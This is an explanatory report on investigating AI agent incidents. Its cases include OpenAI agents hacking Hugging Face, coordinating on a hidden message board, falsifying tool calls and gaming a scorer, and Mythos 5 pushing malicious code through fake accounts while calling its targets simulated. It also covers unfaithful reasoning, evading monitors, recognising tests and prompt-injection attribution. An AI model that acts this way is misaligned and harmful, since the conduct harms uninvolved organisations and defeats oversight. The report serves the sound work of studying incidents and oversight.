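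Investigators can estimate how complete a record is when another source should contain the same events. They draw a random sample of items from the other source and look for each one in the record. The share they find estimates how much the record covers. Financial auditors do this when they pick delivery notes at random and check that each sale appears in the accounts. An auditor who starts from the accounts instead can find invented sales but not missing ones.

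The July message board suited this test well because OpenAI had copied it from Artifactory's storage rather than from the transcripts. A message could therefore be on the board even if the investigators had never received its author's transcript.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

Wijk and colleagues started work at OpenAI on July 29 with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more before they left on July 31. OpenAI had assembled the set by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

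On their second visit, in early August, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and tried to find who had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 285 or so transcripts, the team could find the author of only three of those fifteen. OpenAI later searched in more detail and found who had written six.

OpenAI also ran a larger version of the test. It drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to an author in the set. Because the search had missed some authors, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%. The search for the attack had therefore missed about 70% of the activity behind it.

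For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI used a simpler search, collecting the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13, from both models, that contained the board's location in Artifactory. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 messages from those July dates and traced 93 of them to the exact tool call that had posted them. They traced six more to an agent in the set without finding the exact action, and could not trace the remaining one to any agent.

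### What the samples can support

Small samples leave a range of possible answers, which statisticians express as a 95% interval. At the lower end of the interval, investigators would have had only a 2.5% chance of tracing as many messages as they did. At the upper end, they would have had only a 2.5% chance of tracing so few. For 99 messages out of 100, the lower end is the value of p that solves

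`p^100 + 100 × p^99 × (1 − p) = 0.025`

The two terms on the left are the chances of tracing all 100 messages and of tracing exactly 99. The answer is about 0.946, or 94.6%. The same method gives these intervals for the other samples:

| Sample | Messages traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| About 285 transcripts, first search | 3 of 15 | 4% to 48% |
| Same messages, OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
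| About 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, author found | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

With three messages out of 15, the set could have covered anywhere from a twentieth to nearly half of the attack messages. Because the whole interval was below 50%, Wijk and colleagues had fair grounds for warning OpenAI on August 7 that most of the relevant activity was probably missing. When OpenAI's closer search raised the count to six, the interval reached 68% and no longer firmly supported the warning. The sample of 300 restored that support.

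The recount also shows that the intervals account for chance in sampling the messages, but not for authors in the set whom the search missed. A more thorough search doubled the count for the same 15 messages. If the matches are correct, the measured share of traceable messages is therefore closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Some of the six looser matches in the final sample rely on context such as an agent's name, and agents could post under one another's names. Even if all six were wrong, coverage would probably still be at least 86%.

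The last two rows of the table also measure different things: 99 is the number of messages whose authors are in the set, and 93 is the number that the transcripts show an agent posting. Wijk and colleagues put the first share at well over 95% and the second at a bit over 90%. Both estimates are reasonable, though "well over" is slightly stronger than a sample of 100 can support. The board has about 63,000 messages, so given the interval for the first share, agents outside the set could have written anywhere from a handful to about 3,400 of them.

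### What the test misses

Tracing messages from the board can reveal a missing agent only if that agent posted there. The July agents also left messages elsewhere in Artifactory and shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues' impression was consistent with the estimate, but they did not check it carefully.

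Such an estimate can include only the channels that somebody has found. Wijk and colleagues searched for other channels but missed one where agents wrote messages into the descriptive fields of stored files. They found it through a separate search for deleted messages. In September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that OpenAI's agents had communicated on more than ten previously undisclosed websites. Their evidence came from six groups of outside investigators and from data that Reuters reviewed. Investigators cannot learn how much agents wrote on sites like these by sampling messages from one board, however large the sample.

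Container resets caused a different kind of loss, returning an agent to an earlier state and erasing the latest part of its transcript. The messages it had posted stayed on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from such a gap. The same agent wrote both, and it reasoned about seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending. The test can catch this kind of gap only if the agent posted during it, because commands alone leave no trace on the board.

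Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated the loss separately, from the timing and length of the resets. They calculated a loss of 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. They thought this was too high and settled on 3–4% of activity, but OpenAI redacted the reasons to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders cannot check the lower estimate.

Some transcripts also end too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts had stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know how many other transcripts are cut short. An agent that kept working but posted nothing more would look the same in the record as one that had finished.

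These losses may not be random. Wijk and colleagues saw weak evidence that agents' experiments with falsifying tool calls triggered some of the resets. If so, the missing 3–4% contains a disproportionate share of the conduct that investigators most want to see.

### Putting times back into the transcripts

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the individual times with the time and computing power available. Without those times, investigators would have struggled to establish which agent did something first, or to line up the transcripts with the board.

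Wijk and colleagues estimated the entries' times from points where an agent happened to receive the current time, for example by asking its computer for the date or by loading a web page with a fresh time in its header. They spaced the entries in between evenly. Suppose an agent received the time 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:30 at entry 160. Entry 120 is a third of the way along, so the method dates it to 10:10. But if a single slow command at entry 110 took 20 of those 30 minutes, entry 120 actually came at about 10:23.

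To test the method, the team hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. But agents tended to see the time in bursts, so most trials had a known time close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off.

The team also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the agent had seen a clock, and the rebuilt times were right to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and their rebuilt times were right to within a few minutes. With only ten actions in each group, the 95% interval for the share rebuilt this accurately extends down to 69%, so this check alone cannot rule out many larger errors. The 139,000 trials make frequent larger errors unlikely where known times are dense. Wijk and colleagues accept that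 times in sparse stretches, or near the start or end of a transcript, may be off by hours.

The rebuilt times are good enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but they are weak evidence for the order of events that happened close together. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board, and Wijk and colleagues now think that either the order or the time was wrong, or that it was not tampering. Investigators comparing these transcripts with a website's logs would also have to accept mismatches of a few minutes, which would be suspicious if both clocks were accurate.

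### What the wider set changed

After two visits, Wijk and colleagues were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had seen the term "PHASEONE" in messages and in agents' reasoning, and took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the research into cheating and, while active, had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine of the agents had received work that came from this agent, directly or through others.

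They could see this because they now had nearly all the transcripts, so they could usually find both the agent that wrote a message and the agents that acted on it. With only a minority of the transcripts, they would have been missing either the sender's or the recipient's for most assignments.

Missing transcripts may not have been the main reason the team overlooked the falsified tool calls until that visit. If the earlier set was typical, about 20 of its 285 transcripts also contained such calls. More complete records would not have helped much without the later search for tampering.

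### Searching old logs

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led other developers to search their own records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began on July 23. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by July 24 they had found three incidents in which it had broken into real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

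That review was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator where Wijk and Cotra work, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its scan had missed. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. Staff could not have found it by reading the other runs more carefully.

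Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Checking whether a search finds known incidents is a useful test, but four incidents are a very small sample. A search that catches only 40% of incidents would still have a 2.5% chance of catching all four, so the 95% interval runs from 40% to 100%. The people who designed the search also knew about these incidents beforehand. Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag would add little, because the four incidents involved only seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. Anthropic could learn more by planting transcripts of staged break-ins among the real ones and counting how many the search finds.

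OpenAI's search has taken longer. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported on September 25 that, by one insider's estimate, the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number was still rising as staff worked through internal logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. By October 2, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe case it had identified.

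Outside researchers had found many of the incidents, and Seetharaman and colleagues write that the company did not notice several of them for months. Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June, that the company discovered this in August, and that it told the government on September 10.

One way to test a developer's internal search is to compare its list of incidents with those outsiders find. If outside researchers find ten incidents and nine were already on the list, the list is probably fairly complete. If only three were, many more are probably missing. OpenAI could publish that comparison without naming any victim. The result would still be uncertain, because outsiders mainly find incidents that leave traces on public websites.

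Google and Meta found incidents too. Fortune (2026) reported on August 6 that Meta had confirmed behaviour similar to that in the other companies' cases and promised a full account. Press coverage quoted by Willison describes three intrusions by Google's Gemini in May. Google knew about them in July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

A developer that has reported no incidents may have found some and kept quiet, or may never have searched. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies have to report an incident only once they know about it, which gives a developer little legal reason to look.

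## How far to trust what AI models say about the incident

Even a complete set of transcripts can leave investigators unsure why a model acted, because the model itself wrote most of the evidence about its reasons. It wrote its chain of thought at the time of the act. Its later answers to investigators are closer to testimony, but a fresh copy of the model, unlike a human witness, remembers nothing of the run. Investigators have to show it the transcript or a summary before they question it, so its explanation may be no better than an outsider's reading of the same text.

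A model's chain of thought and its statements after the incident need different tests. If the chain of thought gives a reason for an action, investigators can remove that reason, run the model again and see whether it still takes the action. If a later statement describes how the model would have behaved differently in other circumstances, they can recreate those circumstances and observe what it does.

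### How often models write down what influenced them

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a full account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The team also trained models with a flawed scorer that rewarded wrong answers if a hint pointed to them. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

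Silence in a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence. Suppose investigators think it equally likely that a hidden instruction did or didn't influence an agent, and that the agent would mention such an influence a quarter of the time. If its reasoning never mentions the instruction, the probability that the instruction mattered falls only from 50% to 43%:

`(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43`

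These results apply less well to long and difficult misconduct. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) studied harder tasks and found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need written reasoning to do the task. In MonitorBench, a 2026 test described in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the reasoning likewise revealed less when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it. Breaking into a company over several days takes many such steps, which helps explain why the July agents' reasoning revealed so much.

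METR found that access to a model's reasoning text raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Monitors still missed a fifth of cases.

Reasoning text can help a monitor even if it does not accurately describe how the model reached its decision. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats accuracy as a separate property that current evidence does not establish. The text can also mislead. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Investigators should therefore check a stated reason against the agent's actions before accepting it, especially if the reason excuses the agent.

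### Why the July agents' openness may not last

The July agents wrote about cheating so openly that investigators could study their motives in some detail, which network logs would not have allowed. Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for new recruits. It found that 97 were interested in the test's scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts was the main motive for about 30%. However, the team had no time to inspect the classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

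A search of all the transcripts also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but found none that tried.

Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents expected the scorer to examine their commands but not their thoughts. They suggest that the models may have learned that nobody scores their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. OpenAI has good reason to avoid this training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and it learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning but kept cheating.

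Newer models depend less on written reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how far monitors could rely on the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it still found that the reasoning was legible and that the model did not spontaneously disguise it.

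In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how overseeing models and investigating incidents could become harder (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Some of its figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving a named subject out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands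 of words.

The transcripts from July often ran to millions of tokens (words or word fragments). An attack on that scale would probably still be visible in the reasoning of current models, but a short decision, such as whether to falsify one tool call, might not be.

Outside investigators also need access to the original text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Google's API returns a signed code instead of the reasoning. A company investigating an agent that runs on someone else's model may therefore have to ask the provider for the full chain of thought.

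### When a model's answers contradict its actions

UK AISI investigated an incident of its own in which it could both question the model and rerun it. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking ability. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model called its targets "personas" and described them as simulated.

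If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed this, the incident would have been a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They returned to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. Long agent runs periodically compress their history into a summary so that the model can continue, and the team edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. From each edited summary, they either let Mythos 5 continue the task in a simulation for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

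After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. An investigator who only questioned the model could have wrongly concluded that better information would have prevented the incident.

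Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording, since only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions when asked simply whether the maintainer was real. The gap doesn't prove that the models were lying. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

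The chain of thought was not a reliable guide either. When models attacked, they considered the harm to real people in only 11–57% of runs, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that appeared in the models' answers about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The team calls this motivated reasoning and found similar patterns in Mythos 5's chain of thought.

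A monitor can fail if it accepts this kind of reasoning without checking it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

### Rerunning the model

To rerun an agent, investigators need the same model version, settings, standing instructions and harness, and everything the model had received up to the point where the rerun starts. They also have to supply results for its tool calls. Giving the agent real internet access could repeat the harm, so Järviniemi and colleagues used a simulator that produced realistic results from information in the original transcripts.

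Even when all of this is the same, a model will rarely repeat a long run exactly. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different pick near the start can change the rest of the run. Engineers can turn off the random choice, but tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what else the chips are processing, may still change the output. A single rerun without misconduct therefore doesn't show that someone falsified the original transcript, or that the behaviour was a fluke.

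Investigators can estimate how often the behaviour occurs by running the model many times. UK AISI's 10 cases in 122 runs give a rate of 8%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 15%. Because those runs covered several models, the figure isn't a rate for any one of them, but it can illustrate how many reruns an investigation might need. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

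`n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)`

To estimate the rate to within a margin d, they need roughly

`n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²`

For a true rate of 8%, the requirements are:

| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| See the behaviour at least once, with 95% probability | 36 |
| Estimate the rate to within two percentage points | About 700 |
| Detect that a change has halved the rate, with 80% probability | About 550 with the change and 550 without it |

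The last row matters most for finding a cause, because it compares runs with and without a suspected influence. Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section cut Mythos 5's attacks from every sample to three in 25, so it clearly had an effect. But the remaining attack rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. The July agents shared a message board and divided up the work, so their runs were closer to one trial than to 700. A proper rerun would have to recreate the whole group, including its message board, many times. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this even once, because the company had closed off the main model.

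Investigators can also test whether the behaviour appears in similar situations. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which models could attack uninvolved outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. The original incident was therefore not a fluke. But each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, so the rates apply to agents already in difficulty, not to ordinary use.

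### When the model recognises a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, which can bias the results in either direction. It may attack more freely if it thinks its targets are simulated, or behave better if it thinks testers are checking its conduct.

Both problems affected UK AISI's work. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs in the simulated challenges. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their reruns of the incident because it recognised simulations so often. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. But when the team asked it afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment evaluation. Either Mythos 5 had suspicions that it didn't write down, or the question itself prompted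 the idea.

Later Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the later models have better values or are better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

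Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes reruns of an incident harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, 1,000 reruns would produce only about 40 in which the model wrote nothing about a test. If none of those 40 contained misconduct, the true rate in such runs could still be as high as 9%. The model might also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without mentioning it in its reasoning.

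Good behaviour in a rerun is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Bad behaviour is more informative, even when the model calls the situation a simulation. Mythos 5 called its situation a simulation while attacking a real person, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence despite such statements. Starting a rerun from the genuine transcript, as they did, should make it harder for the model to distinguish from the original event. Investigators can report results separately for runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a simulation and runs in which it did not.

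### METR's proposal

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a standard way to study a model's tendencies after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first examine the misconduct, including which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

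Investigators would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training. They would check whether particular training runs had rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. They would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigation would include ablations, experiments in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

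Wijk and colleagues carried out the narrower kind of investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI on seven agreed questions, six of which closely matched questions in METR's plan. Their terms excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. Transcripts alone can't settle those questions. Investigators would need to be able to run the model or have access to its training history. The July evidence is therefore much better on what the agents did and wrote than on what they were disposed to do.

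### AI agents as analysts

Wijk and colleagues could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. If each had been only two million tokens long, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 100 hours per transcript and about 65 working years for the full set.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, with free credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of conduct, such as tampering with transcripts or deceiving humans. Each time, Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Another analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up the surrounding passages and wrote a report. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis,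 and the investigators checked selected passages by hand.

The analysis agents overlooked real data and reported findings that were false. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten results, but only three to six were genuine. When an agent looked for interesting behaviour without a specific target, many of its claims did not hold up. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

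Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. After one analysis agent played down the falsely labelled change to Hugging Face's code, the team asked a second agent to review the episode. The second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the message board had approved the change. But the board was made up of other agents, many of them involved in the same attack, so its approval did not justify the change. Wijk and colleagues worry that Sol's choice of anecdotes made the agents look more honest, and perhaps more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

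They also concede that they were "not robust to the possibility" that Sol was deceiving them. Copies of Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in unauthorised activity in July. Reading about that cooperation could have made an analysis agent more inclined to cooperate too.

Critics object that if the models really were colluding, asking a participant in the attack to examine the evidence would give investigators false reassurance when they most needed a warning. Wijk and colleagues reply that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. That is a good reason to use AI, but not to use Sol alone. A second model from another developer could have repeated the most important searches, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the transcripts.

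The objection affects some of their findings more than others. Human readers can check a falsified tool call in the transcript once Sol has pointed it out, and OpenAI repeated the team's early estimate of how complete the transcripts were. The objection matters much more for the finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, because that finding depends on Sol having found no stronger evidence in material that nobody else read in full. A biased or dishonest analyst could have produced the same result by leaving things out.

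Hugging Face avoided this particular conflict by using an unrelated model, GLM-5.2. It ran the model on its own machines, so logs containing stolen credentials could stay inside the company, and no outside provider could refuse a request or change the model during the investigation. GLM-5.2 also had a smaller task, and Hugging Face could check some of the results against its own platform logs.

An unrelated model can still be wrong or untrustworthy in its own way. One of the volunteer reports from October described GLM models, among others, trying to get around website restrictions. But if Sol and GLM-5.2 have different weaknesses, investigators can use each to check the other.

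### Checking the analysts

One way to do this is to have two models read the same transcripts without seeing each other's results. Suppose one finds 60 cases of tampering, the other finds 50, and 40 cases appear on both lists. Together they have found 70. If they search independently, the estimated total is

`60 × 50 / 40 = 75`

so about five cases are probably still missing. Two copies of the same model would be a poor choice for this test. Sol often lost track of tampering in background programs, and a second copy would probably overlook the same cases. The two lists would then match closely, and investigators would wrongly conclude that little was missing.

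Planted cases, like the staged break-ins that could test Anthropic's search, can reveal weaknesses that both models share. If an analysis agent finds 36 of 40 planted cases, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 97%. Some of the cases have to be subtle, because the agents' own tests in July were so obvious that a perfect score on copies of them would be weak evidence that the agent can detect careful falsification.

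The same method can test for favouritism. Investigators could give Sol matching accounts of misconduct, half attributed to Sol and half to another developer's model, and compare how often it reports each and how severely it describes them. A clear difference would be a reason to replace Sol as the analyst. Finding none would be less conclusive, since a model that detected the test might behave well only during it.

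To estimate how many cases of cheating an AI monitor missed, UK AISI tested it on examples that people had already identified. The institute still presents the monitor's counts as minimums. Investigators who use an AI to search for evidence should do the same, because the examples that people find first may also be the easiest for a machine to find, in which case the test would underestimate how many the AI misses.

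People also need to read some of the material themselves, including passages that no AI has flagged. They should choose these at random and read them before seeing an AI summary, which could influence their judgement. But if people read 300 unflagged passages and find no misconduct, up to 1.2% of the rest could still contain some, or 1,200 passages in a set of 100,000. They should therefore spend much of their remaining time on the transcripts that matter most to the conclusions. In July, these would have included transcripts from the last hours of the agents that coordinated the attack, which Wijk and colleagues did not examine closely.

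## Deciding between an outside attacker, a fault and the model's own conduct

An agent that pays the wrong account may have obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice. Someone may have edited its system prompt, or the model may have picked the account itself. A bug in the payment software or a thief with the agent's password could also produce the same transfer. To choose among these explanations, investigators work out what records each would have left, then look for records that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

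### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | In the transcript | In out-of-band records | When investigators rerun the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Outside text containing an instruction, then a change of course | A delivery or download of that text shortly before | The misconduct stops when harmless text replaces the instruction |
| Altered weights or standing instructions | Similar misconduct in unrelated tasks from one date onward | A change nobody approved, or a fingerprint that doesn't match the approved version | The approved version behaves properly on the same inputs |
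| The model's own choice | Reasoning that leads to the act without outside prompting | The approved version in use, and the agent's own connections | The misconduct recurs with the approved version and clean inputs |
| Ordinary software fault | A correct request, then a wrong result | Another system misdirecting the request | The request goes wrong even when a simple script sends it |
| A person using the agent's credentials | No matching tool call | A login from an unfamiliar machine, or while the agent was not running | Nothing relevant |

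The transcript column is reliable only if the suspect system could not have falsified the entries. The last row also depends on good records of which identity made each request.

An instruction planted in an earlier session is especially hard to recognise because the agent may recall it as a legitimate rule. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested one attribution method on 64 failures caused by corrupted memory, and it wrongly attributed all of them to the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that operators may respond to this kind of error by retraining a model when they should have quarantined its memory.

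Investigators also need to know how common each cause is. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents. Among the 72 that met their criteria and involved real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injections, so someone who mostly reads security research will suspect injection too readily.

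The counts are rough because victims may never notice a well-hidden instruction and because AI models assigned the causes. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, its labels matched the original ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, but on the root cause in only 55. Some reports also blame an agent for something people did. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

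### An invented payment case

Suppose a company's payment agent sends a supplier's money to the wrong account. The agent's transcript shows an invoice with a hidden instruction to use that account. The case and its probabilities are invented.

Investigators should first check the payment service's log. If the agent requested the right account, the fault lies further along. If it requested the wrong one, two explanations are worth comparing: the instruction diverted the agent, or the agent chose the account through its own conduct. Investigators start by considering them equally likely, then update the odds:

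`new odds = old odds × P(evidence | injection) / P(evidence | own conduct)`

Suppose the agent could not write to the transcript. If injection caused the action, the chance of seeing the instruction there is 0.9. If the agent acted on its own, the chance is 0.02, because a real instruction naming the same account would have to be there by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 45, which raises the probability of injection from 50% to about 98%.

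If the agent could write to the transcript, it might have invented the instruction as an excuse. This raises the chance of seeing the instruction if the agent acted on its own, say to 0.3. The ratio then falls to 3 and the probability of injection to 75%, even though the transcript is the same.

A gateway, which is a machine outside the agent's control, could also log the agent's downloads. Suppose that, given what the transcript shows, the chance of a logged download of the invoice is 0.95 under injection and 0.2 under the agent's own conduct. The second figure isn't zero because the agent could have downloaded a genuine invoice and added the instruction to the transcript afterwards. If the log includes the download, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, and the probability of injection rises from 75% to 93%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.8, or one sixteenth, and the probability falls to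 16%.

If the agent could not write to the transcript, the gateway log would add almost nothing, because investigators would already know that the invoice had arrived and would expect a logged download under either explanation. Multiplying by 4.75 would then count the same fact twice.

A missing entry is strong evidence only if nearly all downloads pass through the gateway. If half of them took another route, the chance of a logged download would fall to 0.475 with an injection and 0.1 without one. The missing entry would then lower the probability of injection only from 75% to 64%. Investigators need to establish that a log would have captured an event before they treat its absence from the log as evidence that it didn't happen. Numbered entries can help rule out a later deletion. Sardianos and colleagues apply similar caution to searches for a cause. When a search finds none, they say,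 the report should state how far the search went, "never exoneration".

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. Wang and colleagues' collection has ten eligible incidents involving payments and trading, four of which they attribute to untrusted instructions. Using that share, or the two in 72 for all real-world harm, gives different answers:

| Starting probability of injection | Agent could not write to the transcript | Agent could write to it | Could write to it; download logged | Could write to it; no download logged |
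|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 75% | 93% | 16% |
| 40% (4 of 10) | 97% | 67% | 90% | 11% |
| 3% (2 of 72) | 56% | 8% | 29% | 0.5% |

The lowest starting figure is probably too low, because thieves have an obvious reason to target payment agents. Ten incidents are also too few to make the 40% figure reliable, and the last two rows assume that every cause other than injection would produce the same evidence as the agent's own conduct. Investigators should therefore show how their conclusion changes with the starting figure. In this case, a transcript that the agent could have written doesn't establish the cause at any of these starting figures.

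### Removing the suspected cause

Even if the invoice did contain the instruction, the agent may have ignored it and chosen the account for another reason. Wang and colleagues test a suspected cause by rebuilding the incident offline in two versions that differ only in that cause. They run agents many times in both and compare the rates of harm:

`effect = P(harm | cause present) − P(harm | cause removed)`

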